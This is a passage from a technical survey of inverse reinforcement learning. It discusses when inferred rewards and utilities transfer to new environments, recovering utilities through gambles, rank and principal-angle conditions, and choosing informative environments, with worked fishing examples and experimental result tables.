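All three models fit the firm's original behaviour and predict the same response to the fixed subsidy. They also give the same value for the subsidy to the firm, about 5.5 in this state, because the unknown constant is the same before and after the change. The size of a percentage subsidy depends on the entry cost, which can't be determined from the data, so that subsidy is not a known addition.

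Apart from known additions, only two of the payoff changes that Kalouptsidi and colleagues examine are safe for every transition model. These are multiplying all payoffs by the same number and adding the same amount to all of them. Removing an action is also safe if the transitions for the remaining actions stay the same. Adding an action is generally not safe, because nobody has observed its payoff.

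#### The scale of the random shocks

Economists' assumption about the distribution of random payoff shocks plays the same role as a known temperature. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that researchers use this assumption twice, first to estimate the payoffs and then to compute the new choices.

The assumed distribution of the shocks matters most for rare actions. If an agent choosing between two actions takes one of them only once in 1,000 choices, the standard distribution implies that this action is worse by 6.9, while normally distributed shocks with the same variance imply 5.6. A bonus of 6 would therefore make the rare action better on average under the normal distribution but not under the standard one.

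Data on actual payments can supply the scale of an inferred reward. In their study of American farmland, Kalouptsidi and colleagues used data on crop returns in dollars to estimate that one unit of payoff in their model was worth about $734 an acre. A researcher can use this estimate to convert a tax into the model's units, but the conversion is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval ran from $358 to $1,110.

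#### Several agents

Adding a known term to an inferred reward is no longer safe in general when several agents respond to one another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which changes its rival's best response. The first firm's behaviour is part of the rival's environment, so the subsidy affects the rival like a change in the transition model, and a term that was harmless because it was constant may now vary.

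### A series of known rewards

Adding one known bonus can make an inferred reward function fail, but observing an optimal expert under a series of known bonuses can reveal the size of the expert's hidden rewards. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who faces many tasks, each with its own known reward R. The person always maximises θ + R, where θ is a hidden reward that is the same in every task. For a driver, R might reward parking the car, and θ might include courtesy to pedestrians. R and θ depend only on the state. θ lies between −1 and 1 in every state and is zero in one reference state.

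#### When the learner chooses the tasks

The learner can build a task in which a person at any state must either stay there for ever or move to the reference state for ever. The person stays if the hidden value θ plus the known added reward R is positive at that state, and leaves if the sum is negative. Suppose a fishing ground has a hidden value of 0.3 compared with the harbour, which is the reference state. The fisher stays when there is no charge, so the learner infers that the value is at least 0. She leaves when the charge is 0.5, so the value is at most 0.5. She stays when the charge is 0.25, so the value is between 0.25 and 0.5.

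Each demonstration halves the remaining range, so seven determine the value to within 0.01. The learner can test all states at once, because the run starts in a random state and the demonstration covers all of them. The number of demonstrations therefore grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of states.

#### When the learner does not choose

In the second version, the tasks arrive in any order, and an adversary may pick them. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the learner has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates an optimal policy.

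The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of hidden rewards that are still possible, and plans with its centre c. Let x list the discounted share of time that the proposed policy spends in each state, and x* the same for the demonstrated policy. After a mistake, the learner knows that

(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε and (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0,

because the proposed policy was the best one for c. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the known reward R and leaves

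(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The true θ therefore lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. Because every mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed proportion, and no cut ever removes the hidden rewards within ε/2 of the true ones, the mistakes must eventually stop.

With d + 1 states, Amin and colleagues prove that the total number of mistakes is at most of the order of d²·log(d/ε). They also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make on the order of d·log(1/ε) mistakes, by asking about one state at a time and setting R so that either answer is equally likely. The upper bound is weak in practice. For 11 states and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula in their proof allows about 1,065 mistakes, and it doesn't limit how late they occur.

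The person also has to notice each mistake. In a version where they see only single runs, they object to any action that falls short by more than ε, then demonstrate a run from that point. Because single runs are noisy, the learner collects a batch of mistakes before each cut, and the bound on the number of mistakes grows roughly with d²/ε².

#### When only the known reward changes

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner who can choose the known rewards but not the environment. A suitable series of known rewards then identifies θ, provided that the available policies differ enough in how they divide their time among the states. No series can reveal a part of θ that, like potential shaping, adds the same constant to the value of every policy. The learner doesn't need to know that part unless the transition model changes.

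## Can demonstrations in several environments remove the ambiguity?

An observer who watches the expert in several environments can keep only the utilities that make the expert's behaviour optimal in all of them. Enough suitable environments determine the utility completely. If the expert is soft-optimal, they also determine the reward function up to a harmless constant. But some environments add no information, and the proof for utilities uses infinitely many environments.

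Observing the expert in another environment rules out a utility only if an agent with that utility would have behaved differently there. The fisher chose a₁, which leads to four grounds with equal probability, over a₂, which leads to the two middling ones. If the fish move so little that a₁ is still best under every utility that fits her first choice, seeing her choose it again rules out none of them. If they move so that a₂ leads to the best ground with probability 0.3 and otherwise to empty water, the best action depends on which of these utilities she has, so her choice rules some of them out. Further demonstrations are therefore informative in the same environments where an inferred utility may fail to transfer.

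The observer can sometimes work out the fisher's best route in the target before seeing her act there. That route depends on whether x, the combined utility of the two middling returns (0.25 and 0.75) divided by the utility of a full catch (1), is above 0.2. Suppose the observer first offers her a choice between a certain return of 0.75 and a 20% chance of 1, with nothing otherwise. If she takes the certain return, U(0.75) is at least a fifth of U(1), so x is above 0.2 and a₁ is the best route. If she would give up the certain 0.75 even for a 10% chance of 1, U(0.75) is at most a tenth of U(1). U(0.25) is smaller still, so x is below 0.2 and a₂ is best. These two choices identify the best route unless U(0.75) lies between a tenth and a fifth of U(1), although they leave most of the utility curve unknown.

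### Finding the point of indifference

Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer could recover the whole utility curve by watching the expert in every possible environment. Their proof uses a standard gamble, a common way of measuring utilities. One action leads to a guaranteed return, and the other leads to a better return with probability q and otherwise to a worse one. The expert takes the guaranteed return when q is close to 0, gambles when q is close to 1, and is indifferent at exactly one value in between. At that value, the utility of the guaranteed return equals q times the utility of the better return plus 1 − q times the utility of the worse one.

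Both outcomes of a gamble start with the same action in the same state, so they share the first reward. This rules out a gamble between returns of 0 and H, because a return of 0 requires the first reward to be 0 and a return of H requires it to be 1. Such a gamble would make the calculation easy, because the model fixes the utility of both returns. Lazzati and Metelli use three overlapping gambles instead.

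Suppose the fisher's true utility is G²/2 and H = 2. The observer doesn't know this, but sees where she becomes indifferent:

| Certain return | Outcomes of the gamble | Value of q at indifference | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 or 1 | 5/12 | U(1.5) = 5/12 · 2 + 7/12 · U(1) |
| 1 | 1.5 or 0.5 | 3/8 | U(1) = 3/8 · U(1.5) + 5/8 · U(0.5) |
| 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 1/4 | U(0.5) = 1/4 · U(1) |

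Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

U(1) = 5/16 + 3/8 · U(1),

so U(1) = 0.5, which is correct. The other two equations then give U(1.5) = 1.125 and U(0.5) = 0.125.

The table also gives the increments directly. At indifference, the ratio of q to 1 − q equals the ratio of the increment below the certain return to the increment above it. The three ratios are 5:7, 3:5 and 1:3, so the four half-unit increments are in the proportions 1:3:5:7. A risk-neutral fisher would be indifferent at q = ½ in all three gambles, and all her increments would be equal.

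Once the observer knows U(1), one more gamble is enough to find the utility of any other return. The gamble is between 1 and H for a return between 1 and H, and between 0 and 1 for a return below 1. To find U(1.25), for example, the observer offers a certain 1.25 against a gamble between 1 and 2. The fisher is indifferent at q = 3/16, which gives U(1.25) ≈ 0.78.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers any problem with at least three states, two actions and two stages. It assumes that the observer sees the expert under every starting state, every transition model and every reward function, and that the expert shows all deterministic optimal policies each time. The last assumption lets the observer tell when the expert is indifferent between two actions, because the expert then demonstrates both, whereas a real expert would normally pick one.

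An observer can do without this assumption by approximating the point of indifference. The observer offers the fisher a certain 1.5 or a gamble between 2 and 1, starting at q = ½. She gambles, so the point of indifference is at most ½. She takes the certain return at ¼ and at 3/8, and gambles again at 7/16, so the point lies between 3/8 and 7/16. Each choice halves the range, as each known charge did in repeated IRL. Seven choices for each of the three gambles, or 21 in all, determine U(1) to within about 0.02. The observer still has to create, or at least find, all these environments.

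Finitely many choices also leave gaps between the returns that the observer tested. Even if U(1) = 0.5 and U(1.5) = 1.125 are known exactly, U(1.25) could be anything in between. Assuming a shape for the utility can narrow the gap. If the utility is convex, for instance, U(1.25) is at most about 0.81.

A more basic assumption is that the expert has the same utility function in every environment. The gambles in the proof involve a single decision, but in Lazzati and Metelli's survey, people's answers to one-off gambles predicted their five-stage plans poorly. An observer could therefore measure someone's attitude to single gambles perfectly and still mispredict their choices in longer problems.

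### Fitting a utility to a few environments

An observer usually has only a few environments and a limited number of recorded runs in each. Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for this case. Both assume that the observer knows the reward functions and can sample the outcome of any action in any state.

A utility's misfit is the amount by which the expert's policy falls short of the best policy under that utility, summed over all the environments. The misfit is zero exactly when the expert's policy is optimal under that utility in every environment.

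CATY-UL tests a utility that the observer supplies. In each environment, it estimates the expert's return distribution from the recorded runs and computes the expert's expected utility from that estimate. It then plans with the estimated transition model to find the highest achievable expected utility, and subtracts the expert's from it. It accepts the utility if these differences, summed across environments, are no more than a chosen tolerance. Because the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the horizon, the algorithm rounds rewards and returns to a grid.

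With enough expert runs, CATY-UL has a high probability of correctly classifying every sufficiently smooth utility whose misfit differs from the tolerance by more than a margin ε. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states or actions. Halving ε takes roughly 16 times as many runs if the guarantee must cover a whole class of utilities at once, compared with four times as many for a single utility.

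TRACTOR-UL instead searches for one utility that fits the demonstrations. It starts from a guess and finds the best policy under that guess in each environment. It then raises the utility of returns that the expert reaches more often than these policies do, and lowers the utility of those the expert reaches less often. After each step, it moves to the nearest utility that is increasing, is not too steep and has the required values at both ends. It outputs the average of all its guesses.

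For example, suppose the algorithm is given only the fisher's first choice and starts from a square-root utility. This utility favours a₂, which leads to returns of 0.25 and 0.75, but she took a₁. The algorithm therefore lowers U(0.25) and U(0.75) and raises U(1). As soon as a₁ becomes the better route, the two return distributions match and the estimate stops changing. With small steps, this happens when x is just below 1. If her true utility is U₁, for which x is about 0.015, the data will not move the estimate any closer to it, and the estimated utility will favour the wrong route after the fish move.

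TRACTOR-UL is guaranteed, with high probability, to return a utility whose misfit is at most ε in the environments where the observer watched the expert. This limits the regret in a new environment only if every utility that fits the expert's behaviour in the observed environments also leads to good choices in the new one.

Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on the survey answers, which come from a single environment, and on simulated experts. On the survey answers, it converged much faster with large steps, whatever utility it started from. For one participant, the best step size was 100. Lazzati and Metelli attribute the advantage of large steps partly to the many utilities that fit a single environment, which make it easy to reach one of them. In simulations with several environments, the best step size could be much smaller, as one would expect if fewer utilities fit. The number of steps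 needed depended on the number of environments but not on the number of states or actions, although each step took longer in larger environments.

### Two environments and one reward function

For reward functions, two environments can be enough. In the swap example, a soft-optimal fisher took route a₁ 73% of the time, which implied only that the advantage of the route and the advantage of harbour A over harbour B added up to 1. After the routes swap harbours, her choices depend on the first advantage minus the second. If she still takes a₁ 73% of the time, the difference is also 1, so the route is worth 1 and the harbours are equally good. If the loan were real, she would now take a₁ less than 1% of the time.

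If an observer knows the temperature and the expert's whole policy, any reward function that fits the policy in one environment differs from the true one only by potential shaping. For a reward function to fit in two environments, its difference from the true one must be potential shaping under both transition models, though the potentials may differ. Adding a constant to every reward always meets this requirement and is harmless. Demonstrations in the two environments determine the reward up to such a constant only if no other change meets the requirement.

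Rolland and colleagues' 2022 paper on learning from multiple experts answers this with a rank condition, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write as

rank[ E − γP⁰, E − γP¹ ] = 2S − 1.

Here S is the number of states. The matrix E assigns a state's value to each action available in that state, and P⁰ and P¹ give the expected value of the next state under the two transition models. The combined matrix has 2S columns. Constant functions always create one linear dependency among them, so its rank is at most 2S − 1. If the matrix has this rank, the two experts' behaviour determines the reward function up to a constant.

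Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in earlier work that if any function of the state and action could be the reward function, exact transfer to all transition models in a region, however small, requires knowing the reward function up to a constant. The rank condition does not cover rewards that also depend on the next state, for which Skalse and Abate found the additional ambiguity.

#### When the environments barely differ

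Even when the rank condition holds, the observer may need a lot of data to estimate utilities precisely. Suppose the second environment differs from the source only in that a₂ leads to harbour A with probability β and otherwise still leads to B. The advantage of a₁ then changes by β times the advantage of harbour A. In principle, any β above zero is enough to determine the harbour's advantage, but the observer has to divide the measured change by β, and a small β magnifies the error. To estimate the harbour's advantage with a standard error of 0.1, the observer needs about 1,000 choices in each environment if β is 1, and about 10 million if β is 0.01.

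Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example where a reward function fits two experts almost perfectly but is the exact opposite of the true one. Both experts earn 1 per period in a good state and nothing in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by β. When β is small, the expert's actions make no difference in the first environment and hardly any in the second, so both experts behave almost as they would if they wanted to be in the bad state. The rank condition still holds for every β above zero.

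In the target, one action keeps the agent in the bad state, and anything else leads to the good state for ever. An agent with the reversed reward function stays in the bad state about 96% of the time when it is there. By the true reward function, it loses 4.81 out of about 16.2, including the bonus for randomness. (The formula printed for the target reverses the roles of the two states at one point, but the figure of 4.81 is correct for the version described here.)

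#### Angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to flat sets with more dimensions. The reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour in one environment form such a set. With limited data, the observer knows only that the true reward function lies in a band around that set. Two environments give two bands, and the true reward function lies where they overlap. The overlap is small if the bands cross at a right angle, but long and thin if they are nearly parallel, so a reward function inside it can be far from the true one.

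The first principal angle is always zero, because both sets allow the same constant to be added. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward function, its optimal policy under any transition model has a regret of at most

ε̂ / [ η σ sin²(θ₂/2) ],

where η and σ depend on the reward functions, the environments and the bonus for randomness. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

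The constants make this guarantee very weak in practice. With the usual bonus for randomness, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The bound gets worse as the expert becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the bound is for the worst case and that its conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for an expert who always takes the best action.

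A second theorem shows that a reward function inferred from only one environment transfers approximately to transition models whose largest principal angle with the source is small. The earlier finding that even a tiny change can be harmful relied on arbitrarily large loans, whereas this theorem limits the size of the rewards, so a small change can do only limited damage.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the second principal angle in a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the probability of a push ranged from 0.01 to 1. Raising this probability increased the angle. When the angle was larger, the recovered reward function was closer to the true one, and it transferred better both to a south wind and to a grid without wind where the actions had different effects.

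### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, an observer will want to collect them in informative environments. Villin and colleagues study an observer who chooses a transition model from a fixed list in each round. A soft-optimal expert then demonstrates the task under that model. Amin and colleagues' learner could instead choose known rewards.

#### The selection rule

For each transition model, one can calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the reward function. Villin and colleagues call this sensitivity the information that the transition model provides about the change. A few runs are enough to detect a change that strongly affects the behaviour, but no number of runs can reveal one that has no effect, such as potential shaping or a change to the rewards of unreachable states.

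Their rule compares the information from one more visit with the information that the observer already has. For a transition model P, let

g(P) = the largest value, over all changes v to the reward function, of (information about v from one visit to P) ÷ (information about v so far).

The observer next visits the environment whose transition model has the highest g. In the swap example, suppose the observer has watched the fisher 100 times before the swap and four times after it. Her behaviour before the swap reveals the sum of the two advantages, and her behaviour after it reveals their difference. Another visit has a g of 1/100 in the old environment and ¼ in the new one, so the observer should go to the new one.

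Once the estimate is accurate enough, g(P) also limits the loss from transfer. With high probability, the regret under P is at most g(P) times a factor that is the same for every transition model on the list. The rule therefore selects the environment where this bound on the current reward function's regret is largest.

Calculating g requires an estimate of the reward function, because the information depends on how the expert behaves. Villin and colleagues' full method therefore begins with a warm-up in which the observer visits the transition models in turn. After that, the largest regret over the list falls roughly in proportion to the total number of runs, if the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and the observer doesn't collect too many runs per round. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward function the listed environments can reveal, not on the number of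 environments. With plain rotation, adding redundant environments to the list weakens the guarantee.

#### What no listed environment reveals

For a transition model that is not on the list, the bound on the regret has a second term:

(a term that shrinks with the number of runs) + (a constant) · g⊥(P) · B².

B is the largest size the rewards may have. The quantity g⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour under P depends on features of the reward function that no listed environment reveals. If there are no such features, the second term is zero. Otherwise, more runs do not reduce it, and the observer needs a different list of environments.

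For example, suppose that in every listed environment a₁ leads to harbour A and a₂ to harbour B, and that only the weather on the way differs. From the fisher's behaviour, the observer can then infer only the sum of the route's advantage and the harbour's, which is the same in every environment. The observer could watch her in any number of such environments without learning what she would do if the harbours were swapped.

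Villin and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the temperature. If the assumed temperature is wrong, or the expert is slightly mistaken about the task, the bound gains another term, proportional to how far the expert's behaviour falls short of optimal. More demonstrations do not remove this term either.

#### Results on unseen transition models

Villin and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each list contained ten deterministic transition models. They designed the "uniformly diverse" lists so that all pairs of models would differ to a similar degree, and the "arbitrarily diverse" lists so that some models would resemble each other while others stood apart. After 100 expert runs, each IRL method planned with its inferred reward function under 1,000 new stochastic transition models, while the copying methods reused the policy they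 had copied.

The table gives the largest loss over the 1,000 models, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Visiting the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
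| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copying designed to be robust across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from one environment, inferring a reward function did worse than copying the policy on both kinds of list. The usual argument for IRL predicts the opposite. Inferring the reward probably did worse because a planner seeks out whatever the inferred reward function overvalues, as in the swap example, while a copied policy only repeats what the expert did.

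On the uniformly diverse lists, nearly all the improvement came from using several environments. Visiting them in turn reduced the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active selection reduced it only a little further. The choice of environment mattered much more on the arbitrarily diverse lists, where visiting them in turn was hardly better than copying. There, active selection mostly chose the most isolated model and models that were informative about many of the others.

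The version without a warm-up gave the best results, but the theorems do not cover it. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, using a third of the rounds for the warm-up increased the largest loss over the listed models by roughly 15%, and using all of them roughly tripled it. The theory also doesn't fully explain the advantage over taking turns. It guarantees an advantage when there are more environments than features to learn, but here there were ten environments and up to 100 unknown rewards.

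The second principal angle doesn't explain the results either. It averaged 0.03 radians on the uniformly diverse lists and 0.57 on the arbitrarily diverse ones, so the bound for two experts would suggest smaller losses on the arbitrarily diverse lists, but the losses there were much larger. The search that built the uniformly diverse lists was meant to produce an angle of about 0.79. One possible reason the angle doesn't explain the losses is that it compares only two transition models at a time. Ten models together can rule out reward functions that no pair of them can.

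#### Mazes without a solution

In a second experiment, the observer could choose among 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of unknown value. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 runs to reach the loss that taking turns reached after 100. But choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than taking turns, although it had worked fairly well in the random environments.

About a third of the mazes had no open path to any goal, and the active rule often selected them. A soft-optimal expert that can move around freely but can't reach a goal moves at random. The observer can infer from this that all the cells within reach are equally good, so none of them is a hidden goal.
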